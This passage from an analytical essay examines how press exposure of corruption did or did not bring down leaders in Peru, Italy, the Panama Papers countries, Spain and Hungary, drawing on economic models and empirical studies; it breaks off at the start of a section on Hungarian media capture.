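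Other accounts point to several causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Peru* attributes the resignation to electoral, human rights and corruption scandals. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* (Santander Joo and Domínguez Avila, 2019) argues that electoral and institutional rules already in place under the regime contributed to its end. Both points are fair. Fujimori needed to look like a democrat, so he had kept a Congress with the power to remove him, and it could use that power once its majority changed. But neither point explains why he gave up in mid-September, seven weeks after his inauguration, and the tape is by far the best explanation for that timing.

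### Does the highest bribe mark the strongest check?

Montesinos typically paid a channel owner about a hundred times what he paid a politician. McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the strongest check on the government, since Montesinos would not have paid so much to neutralise a weak one.

An alternative explanation is that the owners were richer. An extra $10,000 a month was two or three times a judge's official salary, but the owner of a television channel might not notice it. McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were deep in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe. But debt can also raise the price an owner demands. On one tape described in *Camera Has Turned on Peru's TV Stations*, the Channel 5 shareholder Ernesto Schutz asks for at least $12 million, citing his "big needs" rather than the damage his channel could do. Montesinos offers $9 million.

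The size of a bribe also depends on whether the buyer can go elsewhere. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos could look for those ten among 69 opposition members and replace anyone who asked for too much. He bought twelve, plus five more who stayed in their parties as informants. On the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges. He had no such choice with television, because he needed every widely watched channel. McMillan and Zoido give this as one of their two explanations for the high price of television, but it weakens their conclusion, because it would explain why channels cost more than congressmen even if a majority in Congress was worth more to Montesinos than television was.

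The price someone pays for something shows only the minimum it is worth to them. The figures show that Montesinos valued control of television at $3 million a month or more. They show very little about how much he valued the judges, especially since, before the period the data cover, Fujimori had made most of them subject to dismissal.

The price lists leave out the generals, whose attitude may have decided what happened in September. They also combine payments for favourable election coverage with payments for protection from scandal, and nobody can say how much Montesinos paid for each. The Channel 2 contract ran from November 1999 to 9 April 2000, the day of the first-round vote, and the known Channel 4 contract covered the same months. If the contracts did lapse in April, the owners may have had less to lose by September than Montesinos's threats implied.

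And the bribes record only what Montesinos believed. He believed that Canal N was harmless.

A narrower claim holds despite these objections. Montesinos needed to buy only some legislators and judges, but he had to buy nearly every television channel. We can say exactly when that difference protects the public.

### When silence is affordable

Besley and Prat (2005), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, built the standard model of this problem. It works as follows:

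1. There are n identical news outlets. If the incumbent is bad, all of them may obtain proof of it.
2. The incumbent privately offers each outlet a payment to suppress the proof. For every unit of benefit that reaches an outlet, the incumbent must spend τ units. This transaction cost is high where laws, or the way outlets are owned, make it hard to pass favours to them.
3. The outlets that publish share audience revenue of a. Two outlets with the story earn a/2 each, and a single outlet earns all of a.
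4. Voters who see the proof remove the incumbent. If nobody publishes, the incumbent stays and gains r.

If each outlet sold its silence for its ordinary share of the audience, a/n, the total bill would be τa regardless of the number of outlets, and a country with a hundred newspapers would be as easy to capture as a country with one.

The price is higher because of what an outlet could earn by refusing. The incumbent gains nothing from silencing some outlets while another publishes, so it is worth buying either all of them or none. An outlet that receives a serious offer can therefore infer that the others are being paid to keep quiet too. If it refuses, it will be the only one with the story and will earn the whole of a. It accepts only if the payment is worth at least a to it, which costs the incumbent τa. Every other outlet reasons in the same way, so each has to be paid as if it alone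 had the story. Total silence costs nτa, and the incumbent buys it when

nτa < r, or equivalently n < r/(τa).

If a = 2, τ = 1.5 and r = 20, each outlet costs the incumbent 3. Five outlets cost 15, so the incumbent pays and is still 5 better off. Eight outlets would cost 24, which is more than the office is worth, so the press stays free. The dividing line is 20/3, or about 6.7, so seven outlets are enough to keep the press free.

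The number of outlets needed rises in proportion to r. If holding on to power is worth 200, it takes 67 outlets to keep the press free, and if it is worth 2,000, it takes 667. No country has 667 news organisations that can each inform the whole electorate, so when the prize is very large, realistic protection depends on a high τ. With r = 200 and τ = 15, each outlet costs 30 and seven are again enough. Besley and Prat expect τ to be low for state-owned media and for owners with other businesses that a government can help, and higher for outlets with independent or foreign owners. An outlet that cannot be bought at any price has an infinite τ, and in the basic model one such outlet is enough.

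In one extension, instead of paying cash, the government offers outlets exclusive interviews, which cost it nothing. Each outlet stays quiet if an interview that all of them receive is still worth more to it than being the only one to break the story. Here too, having more outlets makes capture harder, because an interview is worth less when more outlets get one.

Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned at least 30% of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because a ruler who stays in power longer also has more time to acquire newspapers. Besley and Prat do not claim that the comparison shows causation.

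### Where Peru breaks the model's assumptions

Montesinos had reason to spend $3 million a month on bribes even though Canal N and El Comercio remained independent. Most Peruvians could not afford cable and did not read a broadsheet, so a story that appeared only in those two outlets did not reach them. The basic model assumes that a single honest outlet informs everyone, in which case the bribes would have been wasted.

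Besley and Prat cover this case in another version of their model, in which some people will switch to whichever outlet has news and the rest stay with their usual one. The incumbent has to buy every outlet if at least half of people will switch, outlets with 62.5% of the audience if one in five will, and outlets with half the audience if nobody will. Montesinos's spending makes sense in a country where only some people will switch, and it worked for several years. The Kouri tape defeated this strategy because the bribed channels began to show the tape themselves. A minute of film of a man pocketing cash was easy to rebroadcast and hard to deny, unlike a newspaper investigation into forged signatures.

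Another assumption of the model is that informed voters can remove the incumbent. Peruvians had just tried to, but Montesinos had bribed members of the board that ran elections, and observers judged the May vote seriously flawed. Still, if votes had not mattered at all, he would have had little reason to spend so much to control what voters saw on television. Fujimori needed a result that looked plausible to Peruvians and to the foreign governments whose approval he had been seeking since 1992.

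Voters did not remove Fujimori. Within two days of the broadcast he promised to leave office out of fear, most likely of the army or Montesinos, and Congress dismissed him when he was already in Japan. Voters chose his successor in June 2001. If an incumbent had no army to fear, no need for foreign approval and no legislature with the formal power of removal, r/(τa) would not matter, because nobody could act on the story even if the press were entirely free.

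## Italy, 1992–2011: a party system that fell to scandal, and Silvio Berlusconi, who survived it

Two days after one tape aired, Alberto Fujimori promised to leave office. Silvio Berlusconi, three times prime minister of Italy, faced about 30 criminal proceedings, according to *Media Coverage of Corruption and Renomination* (Asquer, 2015). Newspapers covered them for almost two decades, yet he won three general elections in that time. Weak institutions can't fully explain his survival, because Italian prosecutors and reporters had brought down most of the country's governing class just before he entered politics to fill the space it left.

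### Accusations that few voters heard about

The Christian Democrats governed Italy with smaller allies from 1946 to 1994. Governments lasted less than a year on average, but the same parties always formed the next one. Refworld's *Countries at the Crossroads 2011* (2011) describes how these parties' leaders came to dominate the state and its jobs.

Until 1993, prosecutors had to ask the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, to lift a deputy's immunity before they could proceed against him or her. *Legislative Malfeasance and Political Accountability* (Chang, Golden and Hill, 2010) uses more than a thousand of these requests to follow deputies' careers through the first eleven postwar legislatures, from 1948 to 1994. The requests are useful evidence because they record accusations whether or not newspapers reported them.

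An investigation typically did not discourage a deputy from standing again. For ten legislatures, voters re-elected accused deputies about as often as the rest, and punished them only at the end of the eleventh, in 1994. Prosecutors had been accusing deputies for decades, but newspapers and television began telling voters about it on a large scale only in the early 1990s. Chang and colleagues concluded that a free and vigilant press is necessary for holding politicians to account, and that an independent judiciary has little effect on elections if the public does not hear about its work. J-Source's *Journalism solution to malfeasance and accountability* quotes them as describing "apparent indifference" among voters who lack such reports.

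This only partly supports the view that the press is the strongest check. Every accusation in the data came from a prosecutor, so the study cannot show what newspapers would have achieved alone. Research on Spanish mayors suggests that voters react much less to a scandal when no judge has brought charges. The requests are also an imperfect measure of corruption. In a similar dataset of 1,125 requests, Ceron and Invernizzi (2023) found that almost half concerned offences of opinion, such as defamation, and they warn that people can start a corruption scandal by denouncing a political rival.

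### Clean Hands

In February 1992, police in Milan arrested the Socialist manager of an old people's home for taking a bribe. The investigation that followed, known as Clean Hands, spread to other cities and then to the national party leaders. By May 1993, prosecutors were investigating 205 of the 630 deputies, though not all of them for corruption. Todesco's *Scars Are Forever. Corruption Episodes Haunt Democracies for Decades* reports that three-quarters of the Christian Democratic and Socialist members of parliament eventually faced corruption charges. Italian television news had not covered political corruption before the investigation. In 1993 the scandal was on almost 90% of newspaper front pages.

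In April 1993, the Chamber of Deputies refused to let prosecutors pursue most of their charges against Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader and a former prime minister. A crowd threw coins at Craxi outside his hotel in Rome the next day, and that autumn parliament gave up its power to block prosecutions of its members. Nixon had provoked a similar reaction by dismissing Archibald Cox. In both cases the public could see the attempt to stop the investigation, and its reaction allowed the investigation to continue.

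The old governing parties kept only a handful of seats in the March 1994 election, and 71% of those elected were new to parliament. Asquer compared what happened to accused deputies with what happened to other deputies in that election and three others.

| Election | Deputies accused of corruption | Accused deputies whose party renominated them | Accused deputies re-elected | Other deputies re-elected | News coverage of corruption before the vote |
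|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 39 | 82% | 54% | 53% | Low |
| 1994 | 162 | 18% | 6% | 40% | High |
| 2008 | 23 | 91% | 74% | 56% | Low |
| 2013 | 37 | 35% | 24% | 40% | High |

The end of the Cold War had made anti-communist voters less afraid to desert the Christian Democrats, and Italy changed its electoral system between 1992 and 1994. Either change might explain the 1994 result on its own, but neither explains the drop between 2008 and 2013, when the electoral rules stayed the same. However, there were only 37 accused deputies in 2013, so the gap between them and their colleagues is statistically weak. Four elections are also too few to rule out the possibility that editors wrote about corruption because the public was already angry.

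Most accused deputies lost their seats because their parties left them off the ballot. Asquer (2015), in *Media Coverage of Corruption and Incumbent Renomination*, argues that party leaders weigh the money and votes a corrupt member brings in against the damage to the party's reputation, and that press coverage increases the damage. Accused members whose cases appeared in more newspaper articles were less likely to be renominated. Asquer, Golden and Hamel (2020), in *Corruption, party leaders, and candidate selection*, add that leaders are better than voters at removing such members, because voters have many other things to consider and leaders mostly want to win.

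So party leaders enforced the punishment because they feared voters, but a leader was unlikely to punish himself. In January 2013, Berlusconi announced that his party would not renominate deputies under investigation or on trial for corruption. Though a defendant himself, he ran for the Senate and won. A founder who holds most of a company's votes has the same advantage, and can fire an exposed executive without risking dismissal.

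### Three television channels

Berlusconi owed his television business to Craxi, his longstanding patron, who overrode the courts as prime minister. Italian law allowed private channels to broadcast only locally, and Berlusconi got round it by having many local stations show the same programmes at the same time. The Constitutional Court had declared such arrangements illegal in 1981. In October 1984, prosecutors in Turin and Rome demanded that his transmitters be switched off. Craxi issued an emergency decree that legalised the broadcasts, and parliament later turned it into law. By 1990, Berlusconi's three channels reached 98% of the population.

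*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) gives this history and explains why Berlusconi ran for office. By his own account, he had no plans to run before the scandals of 1992–93. As the governing parties collapsed, he feared a victory for the left, which wanted to reform the media industry. He founded a party, Forza Italia, about three months before the 1994 election, presented himself as a political outsider, and won. Clean Hands, the investigation that had ruined his patron, also gave him the opportunity to win office.

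Durante and colleagues used differences in signal strength caused by terrain to compared towns that could receive Berlusconi's television channels before 1985 with similar towns that got them later. The towns with early access gave Forza Italia about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and the difference lasted until 2008. Among people who had first watched as young children or after the age of 55, it was close to ten points. The channels carried no news programmes until 1991, so early viewers were watching soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows. People who had grown up with the channels scored lower as adults in literacy and numeracy and took less interest in politics, and such voters favoured Berlusconi. The older viewers became attached to the channels and later watched their news.

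That news favoured him. *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (Durante and Knight, 2009) measured how long politicians from each side spoke on the six main channels between 2001 and 2007. A neutral channel should give the government the same share of time whichever side is in power. On the public channels, the government's share stayed at about two-thirds. Relative to the public channels, its share on Berlusconi's channels was 34.6 percentage points higher when the right governed than when the left did.

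*Telecracy* (Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso, 2015) counts six of Italy's seven national channels as under Berlusconi's control while he was prime minister, because the government also influenced the public broadcaster, RAI. That slightly overstates his control. Durante and Knight found that RAI's third channel stayed close to the left throughout, and that some left-wing viewers moved to it when political control of the main public channel changed. Right-wing viewers watched more public news, which was still to the left of the news on Berlusconi's own channels. These changes in viewing offset only part of the shift in RAI's coverage.

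The best estimate of how much slanted television helped Berlusconi comes from its sudden loss of viewers. Between 2008 and 2012, Italy replaced analogue television with digital, region by region, and the number of free national channels rose about tenfold. In Piedmont, the western towns switched six months before the 2010 regional election and the eastern towns six months after it. Barone and colleagues compared towns on either side of the boundary and found that the switch reduced the vote share of the candidate of Berlusconi's coalition by between 5.5 and 7.5 percentage points. The drop was larger where voters were older and less educated.

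Everyone in Italy knew who owned the channels, so it is puzzling that viewers had not learned to discount them. Barone and colleagues offer a model in which each news report m equals the true difference in quality between the candidates, q, plus a constant slant, s:

m = q + s.

A fully rational viewer who sees flattering reports year after year works out the slant, s, and subtracts it, so in the long run it has no effect. Other viewers subtract only (1 − λ)s, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily they are persuaded. If s is 10 and λ is 0.3, they subtract 7, and the remaining 3 points stay in the candidate's favour for as long as they keep watching. The fall in Piedmont suggests that many Italians did not fully subtract the slant.

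The people who left the old channels mostly watched films, children's programmes and other entertainment, and they used newspapers and the internet no more than before. Berlusconi's side therefore lost votes because fewer people saw favourable coverage of it, without anybody learning of a new scandal. Montesinos used television differently in Peru, where he paid channels to keep evidence off the air. Italian newspapers freely printed the evidence against Berlusconi, but his channels gave viewers reasons to like him anyway.

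### Laws and time limits

As prime minister, Berlusconi could also change the rules prosecutors worked under. In June 2003, while he was on trial in Milan on a charge of bribing judges, his majority passed a law suspending criminal proceedings against the holders of the highest state offices, including the prime minister. The Constitutional Court struck it down in January 2004. His next government passed a similar law in 2008, and the court struck that down in October 2009. *Thou Shalt Be Saved from Trial*, a commentary on the second ruling, found the law unmatched in Europe, both in how much it covered and in being passed as an ordinary statute. Reddy, Schularick and Skreta (2012), in *Immunity*, conclude that only the Constitutional Court stopped him from using immunity to avoid prosecution.

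The court could do so because he did not control who sat on it. Parliament elects five of its fifteen judges, the president of the republic appoints five, and the senior courts choose the other five. Fujimori, in a similar position, had got Congress to remove three members of Peru's Constitutional Tribunal. Berlusconi had a majority to pass ordinary laws, but he was far from having the power to replace the judges who reviewed them.

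Delay served Berlusconi better than immunity. Italian cases go through a trial and up to two appeals, and a defendant escapes punishment if the limitation period runs out before the final ruling. By 2005, he had already escaped conviction this way several times, according to European Sources Online. That year, his majority shortened the period for many offences, including bribery. In February 2012, a Milan court ended his trial on a charge of paying the British lawyer David Mills to give false evidence, because the period had run out. Expired cases were not acquittals, but they helped him politically because he could still truthfully say that no final judgment had found him guilty.

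### Voters who knew

In 2008, Berlusconi's coalition won 47% of the vote, although only 30% of the electorate thought he was honest (Garzia 2010). Even if everyone who thought he was honest voted for him, many of his supporters must have thought otherwise. More reporting on his conduct would have told these people little they had not already assumed.

The television research can explain only part of this. If the 2008 coalition had lost the full 7.5 points measured in Piedmont, it would still have won almost 40% of the vote, though this is a rough estimate because it applies the result from one region's election to the whole country.

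Partisan loyalty probably explains much of the rest. Some supporters doubt the charge against an exposed leader because they distrust whoever makes it, and more evidence can help persuade them. It doesn't help with those who accept the charge and still prefer a dishonest leader of their own side to an honest one from the other. Suppose a voter values keeping the left out of government at 10 and puts the harm of having a crook as prime minister at 6. That voter will choose Berlusconi even if his guilt is certain, and will abandon him only if the harm rises above 10 or another acceptable party appears.

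Berlusconi appealed to the first kind of supporter by describing his critics as political opponents. He said for years that left-wing magistrates were persecuting him. When The Economist listed the investigations against him before the 2001 election and judged him "not fit to lead the government of any country", he sued for libel (Dawn, *Berlusconi is not fit to hold high office*) and went on to win the election. Albertazzi's *Introduction* (2005) disputes the claim that foreign criticism of him was anti-Italian prejudice or "a communist plot". In April 2002, he accused the journalists Enzo Biagi and Michele Santoro and the comedian Daniele Luttazzi of making "criminal use" of public television. All three soon lost their programmes on RAI.

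Berlusconi could build on existing distrust of the courts. In *Dirty Hands*, Serbanescu (2000) writes that the public had lost confidence in the judiciary by the end of the 1990s, after repeated news of corrupt judges and questionable witnesses. In September 1999, thousands of people at a party rally cheered Giulio Andreotti, a seven-time Christian Democratic prime minister, the same month he faced a jury on charges of murder and collusion with the mafia.

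Clean Hands itself may have added to the cynicism. According to research that Todesco summarises, Italians who had first voted in 1994 still trusted parliament and government less than other Italians did more than twenty years later, and were 9% more likely to vote for populist parties in 2018. They trusted the police and the media no less than others did. Exposure on that scale removed the guilty politicians, but it also led young voters to expect dishonesty from politicians in general, which made Berlusconi's record look less exceptional.

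Berlusconi's party had little reason to desert him. He had created it, and it had few members and little local organisation. From the 2006 election onwards, Italians voted for fixed lists of candidates drawn up by party leaders, so a member of parliament who turned against him risked losing the next nomination. By contrast, the Republican senators who abandoned Nixon had won their seats in their own states.

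The second kind of supporter, who knew and didn't mind enough, became easier to win over in 2013. In 2007 the comedian Beppe Grillo had gathered about 350,000 signatures for a ban on convicted criminals in parliament. The Five Star Movement, which grew out of that campaign, took 25.5% of the vote in 2013 and gave disgusted right-wing voters an alternative to the left. Durante and colleagues found that in the towns that had received Berlusconi's channels early, his party's extra support had disappeared by 2013 and the Five Star Movement did better than elsewhere.

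### What ended his premiership, and what the courts did later

Berlusconi resigned on 12 November 2011 because Italy was close to being unable to borrow. Investors were demanding about 7% interest on its ten-year bonds, a level at which other euro countries had needed rescue loans. On 8 November, the Chamber had approved the public accounts with only 308 votes, eight short of a majority of its 630 members, which showed that he could no longer pass the measures lenders wanted. He was forced out by bondholders, who cared about the debt rather than the trials, and by a few deputies from his own side, not by any new revelation.

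Years of exposure may still have helped to thin his majority. Gianfranco Fini, who had merged his own party with Berlusconi's, broke with him in July 2010 after a dispute partly about colleagues under investigation, and took more than 30 deputies with him. That December the government survived a confidence vote by 314 to 311. In June 2011, after months of reports about parties at Berlusconi's villa and a trial for paying a minor for sex, more than 90% of referendum voters chose to repeal a law that let him postpone court hearings. None of this removed him, and he might well have served out his term in a calmer economy. But because Fini's group had already left, he could no longer lose 30 deputies' votes in a crisis and stay in office, as he could have with the majority he won in 2008.

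The courts finally secured a definitive conviction once Berlusconi was out of government. On 1 August 2013, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, upheld his conviction for tax fraud in his television company's purchase of film rights. It had brought the hearing forward because the time limit on part of the case was about to expire. He was sentenced to four years, but a general pardon cancelled three, and he served the rest as community service in a care home. The conviction also disqualified him from parliament under an anti-corruption law that his own party had helped pass in 2012. He threatened to bring down the coalition government that his party had joined, but several of his ministers refused to follow him, and the Senate expelled him in November. A court lifted the disqualification in 2018, and voters returned him to the Senate in 2022.

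## The Panama Papers, 2016: one leak, 88 countries

Nixon, Fujimori and Berlusconi faced different evidence in different decades, so it is hard to tell how much their fates depended on the institutions around them. The Panama Papers allow a better comparison. They were 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies, often for clients who wanted to hide what they owned. Somebody leaked them to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) coordinated more than 500 reporters in nearly 90 countries, and on 3 April 2016 outlets in 76 countries simultaneously published their first stories.

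The documents came from a firm in Panama, so a president elsewhere could not easily find or frighten the source. No government could buy off a hundred news organisations, most of them abroad. So in almost every country, a source had talked and someone had published. Large differences in what followed must have arisen later, from whether people in each country acted on the story.

The comparison is not a true experiment, because the documents contained more about some leaders than others. They concerned Iceland's prime minister and his wife, the children of Pakistan's prime minister, close associates of Malta's prime minister, and friends of Russia's president. Owning an offshore company is also usually legal, so the same kind of document could prove a crime in one case and only cause embarrassment in another.

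### What followed, country by country

Lucas Graves and Nabeelah Shabbir counted the leak's outcomes in the Reuters Institute's *Gauging the Global Impacts of the ‘Panama Papers’ Three Years Later* (2019). They read 130 posts about the leak on ICIJ's blog, added items from its Twitter feed, and confirmed and updated these items through news searches where they could. They found 147 outcomes over 35 months. For each kind of outcome, they then calculated the share of the 88 countries with significant reporting on the leak where it had occurred at least once.

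| Outcome by March 2019 | Share of the 88 countries |
|---|---|
| Official inquiry or discussion of any kind | 45% |
| Investigation by a public agency (included in the row above) | 34% |
| Consequence for a particular person or company | about 33% |
| Concrete reform, such as a new law | 18% |
| Backlash against journalists | 17% |
| A public official losing office | 8% |
| No impact, or only backlash | 39% (34 countries) |

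Officials opened inquiries far more often than anyone lost a post, probably because a government gives up little by opening one. Most penalties fell on private companies and individuals, and more than a third of the penalties were tax measures such as fines and the recovery of unpaid tax. Only six current or former high officials were prosecuted, forced out or otherwise held directly to account.

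The 8% figure includes many countries where the documents implicated no serving official, so it does not mean that 92% of exposed leaders survived. Calculating a survival rate would require the number of countries where the documents implicated one, which Graves and Shabbir do not give.

Their data have other weaknesses, most of which they point out themselves. The journalists who worked on the leak also logged its results, and they depend on donors who like to see results, so they had a reason to overcount. But a blog run from Washington will also have missed some developments elsewhere. Some of the events counted might have happened without the leak. The percentages are approximate because the counts include responses by bodies such as the European Union, which are not among the 88 countries. The counts also don't distinguish reforms that changed a great deal from those that changed almost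 nothing.

The geographical pattern is clear despite these problems. Wealthy democracies in Europe and North America typically combined inquiries, penalties and at least one reform, with little backlash. China, Russia and Turkey were among the countries where Graves and Shabbir found only backlash. The 15 countries with any backlash had a median rank of 92 in the World Press Freedom Index, about halfway down. But there were exceptions, such as Finland, where tax authorities threatened to raid reporters' homes to seize documents.

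### Iceland, Pakistan, Malta and Russia

Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, lost his post two days after the Panama Papers were published. Reporters revealed that his family had an interest in an offshore company that stood to gain from the bailout of Iceland's failed banks. Thousands protested outside parliament the day after publication. The next day he asked the president to dissolve parliament, the president refused, and his own party replaced him with his deputy. Nobody had to prove a crime, because an Icelandic prime minister needs the support of a majority in parliament, and he could no longer count on it.

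Even in Iceland, the outcome depended on the person. Bjarni Benediktsson, the finance minister and leader of the other party in the coalition, had also held a stake in an offshore company that appeared in the leak. He kept his post and became prime minister nine months later.

In Pakistan, it took almost 16 months to remove the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. The documents connected his children with offshore companies that owned flats in London. Parliament, where Sharif had a majority, did not act against him, so opposition politicians went to the Supreme Court. It ordered an investigation and, in July 2017, disqualified him from office on the narrow ground that he had not declared a salary owed to him by his son's company in Dubai. In 2018, courts fined him $10.6 million and sentenced him to prison twice.

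The Supreme Court could act without Sharif's consent, but others may have influenced it. The investigating team included officers from two military intelligence agencies. The army had overthrown Sharif in 1999, and he later blamed its leaders for his removal by the court. If he was right, the leak gave a stronger rival a lawful way to remove him. The penalties also did not last. A high court overturned both convictions in late 2023, and the anti-corruption group Transparency International's *Panama Papers*, a 2026 review marking the leak's tenth anniversary, reports that a Supreme Court decision in 2023 reversed the original ruling as well.

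Malta's prime minister, Joseph Muscat, stayed in office for more than three years after the leak. The journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia reported that people in his inner circle had companies in tax havens. Prosecutors charged none of them, and Muscat won an early election in June 2017. That October a bomb in Caruana Galizia's car killed her. She was facing more than 40 libel suits at the time.

The leak had not forced Muscat out, but the murder investigation did. In 2019 a taxi driver who admitted to being the middleman received a pardon in exchange for testimony. Police arrested Yorgen Fenech, a businessman whose consortium had won a government contract to build a power station, as he was sailing away from Malta on his yacht. Mass protests followed, and Muscat resigned, as ABC News' *Jury in Malta acquits businessman in killing of investigative journalist* (2026) recounts. In 2021, after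 he had left office, an independent inquiry concluded that the state bore responsibility for the killing because of a culture of impunity at the highest levels of government. Courts have sentenced five men for their parts in the murder. A jury acquitted Fenech of ordering it in September 2026, and *Jury acquits Maltese business tycoon in the murder of Daphne Caruana Galizia* (Sadek, 2026) reports that the vote was eight to one.

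Muscat's fall is therefore weak evidence for the power of the Panama Papers themselves. Voters had heard about the offshore companies by June 2017 and re-elected him. He resigned after police arrested a prominent businessman for murder and crowds filled the streets. Police and prosecutors had not acted on the reports about the offshore companies, but they did act on the murder, which had shocked Europe.

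In Russia, no one at the top faced consequences. Novaya Gazeta, an independent Moscow newspaper, was one of ICIJ's partners, so Russians could read the story in their own language. Reporters had traced about $2 billion through companies linked to friends of Vladimir Putin, including the cellist Sergei Roldugin. Putin said on television that the published information about offshore companies was accurate, that Roldugin had spent nearly all the money on musical instruments, and that American officials were behind the publication. Putin had no need to deny the facts because he controlled parliament and the prosecutors. The closest thing to enforcement came from abroad in 2023, when a Zurich court convicted four bankers of failing to check where the money in Roldugin's accounts came from.

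Iceland had both the most direct evidence and the strongest institutions, so some of its contrast with Russia may be due to the documents rather than the institutions. In Pakistan the evidence was also indirect, since the documents concerned the leader's relatives rather than the leader, yet he still lost his post. This suggests that differences in the documents are not the whole explanation.

### Spanish mayors, with and without charges

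Towns in one country share laws, courts and national newspapers, so they are easier to compare than Iceland and Russia. Costas-Perez, Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro (2012), in *Corruption scandals, voter information, and accountability*, studied Spanish local governments during a construction boom, when developers were bribing town halls to change land-use plans. They found that incumbents lost up to 14% of the vote if they faced corruption charges and the press had covered the case extensively. Incumbents lost no votes if a court dismissed the case or a complaint to the courts led to no further action.

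The economists explain their method in an earlier working paper, *Corruption scandals, press reporting, and accountability* (2011). A think tank had hired a journalist in each province to collect newspaper stories about local corruption, and the economists added to its database through their own searches. Because the think tank was close to the Socialist party, they checked its list against one compiled by the right-wing newspaper El Mundo, and found no sign of partisan bias. They then compared how the governing parties' vote had changed in 241 towns that had their first scandal before the 2007 local elections and in 4,360 towns that had never had one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed advantage that a popular mayor enjoys. The average loss was about 4%, rising to about 9% where newspapers had run more than ten stories.

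Publication itself seems to reduce the vote, beyond any effect of voters in the 241 towns noticing the corruption for themselves. Costas-Pérez and colleagues tested this with a second comparison, against towns where corruption had occurred before the election but newspapers reported it only afterwards. The average loss was 5.4%, compared with about 3.7% in the first comparison. The second figure may be too high, because newspapers may look harder at mayors who are already in trouble.

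The finding about charges is less secure. Legal experts had classified the seriousness of cases in only 133 towns, and the results changed between the two versions. In the working paper, the largest vote loss was 12%, and uncharged incumbents still lost up to 4% if coverage was wide. In both versions, accusations that made no progress in court did incumbents little harm. In the working paper they even seemed to help, perhaps because voters concluded that opponents had made them up.

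When national and regional newspapers covered a scandal widely, the incumbent lost about 10.5% of the vote if local papers didn't cover it, and only about half as much if they did. A Spanish town typically has one newspaper, often with council funding, and the economists suspect that councils influenced what it printed. If they are right, captured local papers protected incumbents by softening scandals that voters would have heard about anyway.

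Incumbents can also lose votes over a scandal and still stay in office. Those in the corrupt towns typically led by around ten points, enough to survive an average scandal, and only about 30% of those accused before the 2007 elections were voted out. Some voters may also have gained from the corruption, since a project whose building permit was obtained with a bribe can still bring jobs. The thesis chapter *Corruption and corruption scandals*, by numeroteca, describes research on the 2011 elections which found that Spanish voters punished mayors more heavily when the town had not benefited from the wrongdoing.

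### Press freedom where voters cannot remove anyone

Bhattacharyya and Hodler (2015), in *Media freedom and democracy in the fight against corruption*, asked the same question about whole countries. In their model, a dishonest politician can steal now and risk losing office, or behave now and steal later. Three quantities decide the choice:

- Π is the probability that the public finds out about the theft, which rises with press freedom.
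- D is the politician's chance of staying in office with public support, minus the chance of staying without it.
- ψ is the share of a term's gains that the politician gives up by behaving honestly.

The politician behaves if

ΠD ≥ ψ.

If ψ is 0.5 and D is only 0.1, the politician steals even when exposure is certain, much like the official in Lindstedt and Naurin's bribery model who faces little risk of punishment. If D is zero, a freer press reveals more corruption but prevents none, much as in Russia in 2016.

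Bhattacharyya and Hodler tested the model on 129 countries between 1980 and 2007, again using difference-in-differences. They found that democracy and media freedom both reduce corruption, and that each reduces it more when combined with the other. *Media Freedom and Democracy*, their 2012 working paper, uses a corruption scale from 0 (most corrupt) to 6 (least). It estimates that in a country like Angola, a substantial improvement in democracy would raise the score by about 0.3 if the press stayed unfree, and by about 0.8 if the press were as free as Botswana's.

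The same estimates imply very little for a free press on its own. Going from an unfree press to a free one changes the corruption score by

−1.10 + 1.23 × democracy,

where democracy runs from 0 to 1. The result is negative, meaning more corruption, until democracy reaches about 0.9, and even in a full democracy the gain is only 0.13. This probably doesn't mean that newspapers cause corruption. The scale measures how corrupt a country appears to expert observers, and a free press gives them more to observe. But it does mean that these data cannot show how much corruption the press prevents.

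The two influences are also difficult to separate, because countries with free elections nearly always have a free press (the correlation is 0.86). In the working paper, the results lost statistical significance when Bhattacharyya and Hodler looked only at changes within each country. They report that the main results of the 2015 version, which used a different method, remain significant when tested the same way.

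Courts may depend on the press less than voters do. *Press freedom and corruption* (2019) also found that democracy needs a free press to deter corruption, but that the rule of law reduces corruption with or without one. This may be because prosecutors can find evidence themselves, as the FBI did in Watergate, while voters, like the Italians who kept re-electing accused deputies, mostly have to learn about it from the press.

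### Ten years later

After the leak, more countries changed their rules than removed an official, partly because international bodies could pressure governments. Panama made tax evasion a crime in early 2019, after other governments had repeatedly blacklisted the country, and Lebanon lifted bank secrecy protections to avoid being blacklisted. Tax authorities worldwide recovered about $1.2 billion, according to the German broadcaster DW.

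In its 2026 review, Transparency International judged the progress real but uneven and often fragile. The European Union required its members to set up public registers of companies' real owners, and Nigeria and Indonesia introduced their own disclosure rules. The United States passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, but legal challenges and weaker implementing rules have since reduced its effect. In many countries, anti-money-laundering rules still only partly cover lawyers who set up companies for clients. Transparency International campaigns for stricter rules and so has reason to dwell on the gaps, but its account is easy to check because it names specific laws and places. Mossack Fonseca closed in 2018, but people who want to hide what they own can still get shell companies elsewhere, including in the Caribbean.

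## Hungary, 2010–2026: captured media and the government's defeat

Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 until voters removed them in April 2026. By the end, loyalists controlled roughly 80% of the country's media and held top posts in the judiciary. Reporters kept publishing evidence of corruption, but the people they wrote about faced very few consequences. Orbán stayed in power through sixteen years of such reports, whereas Fujimori had given way within two days of a single broadcast.

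Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest, calls Viktor Orbán's system an informational autocracy. Such a government holds elections and uses little open violence. It stays in power by using media control and a constant show of competence to persuade people that the leader is popular and that nobody else could do the job.

### How the capture worked

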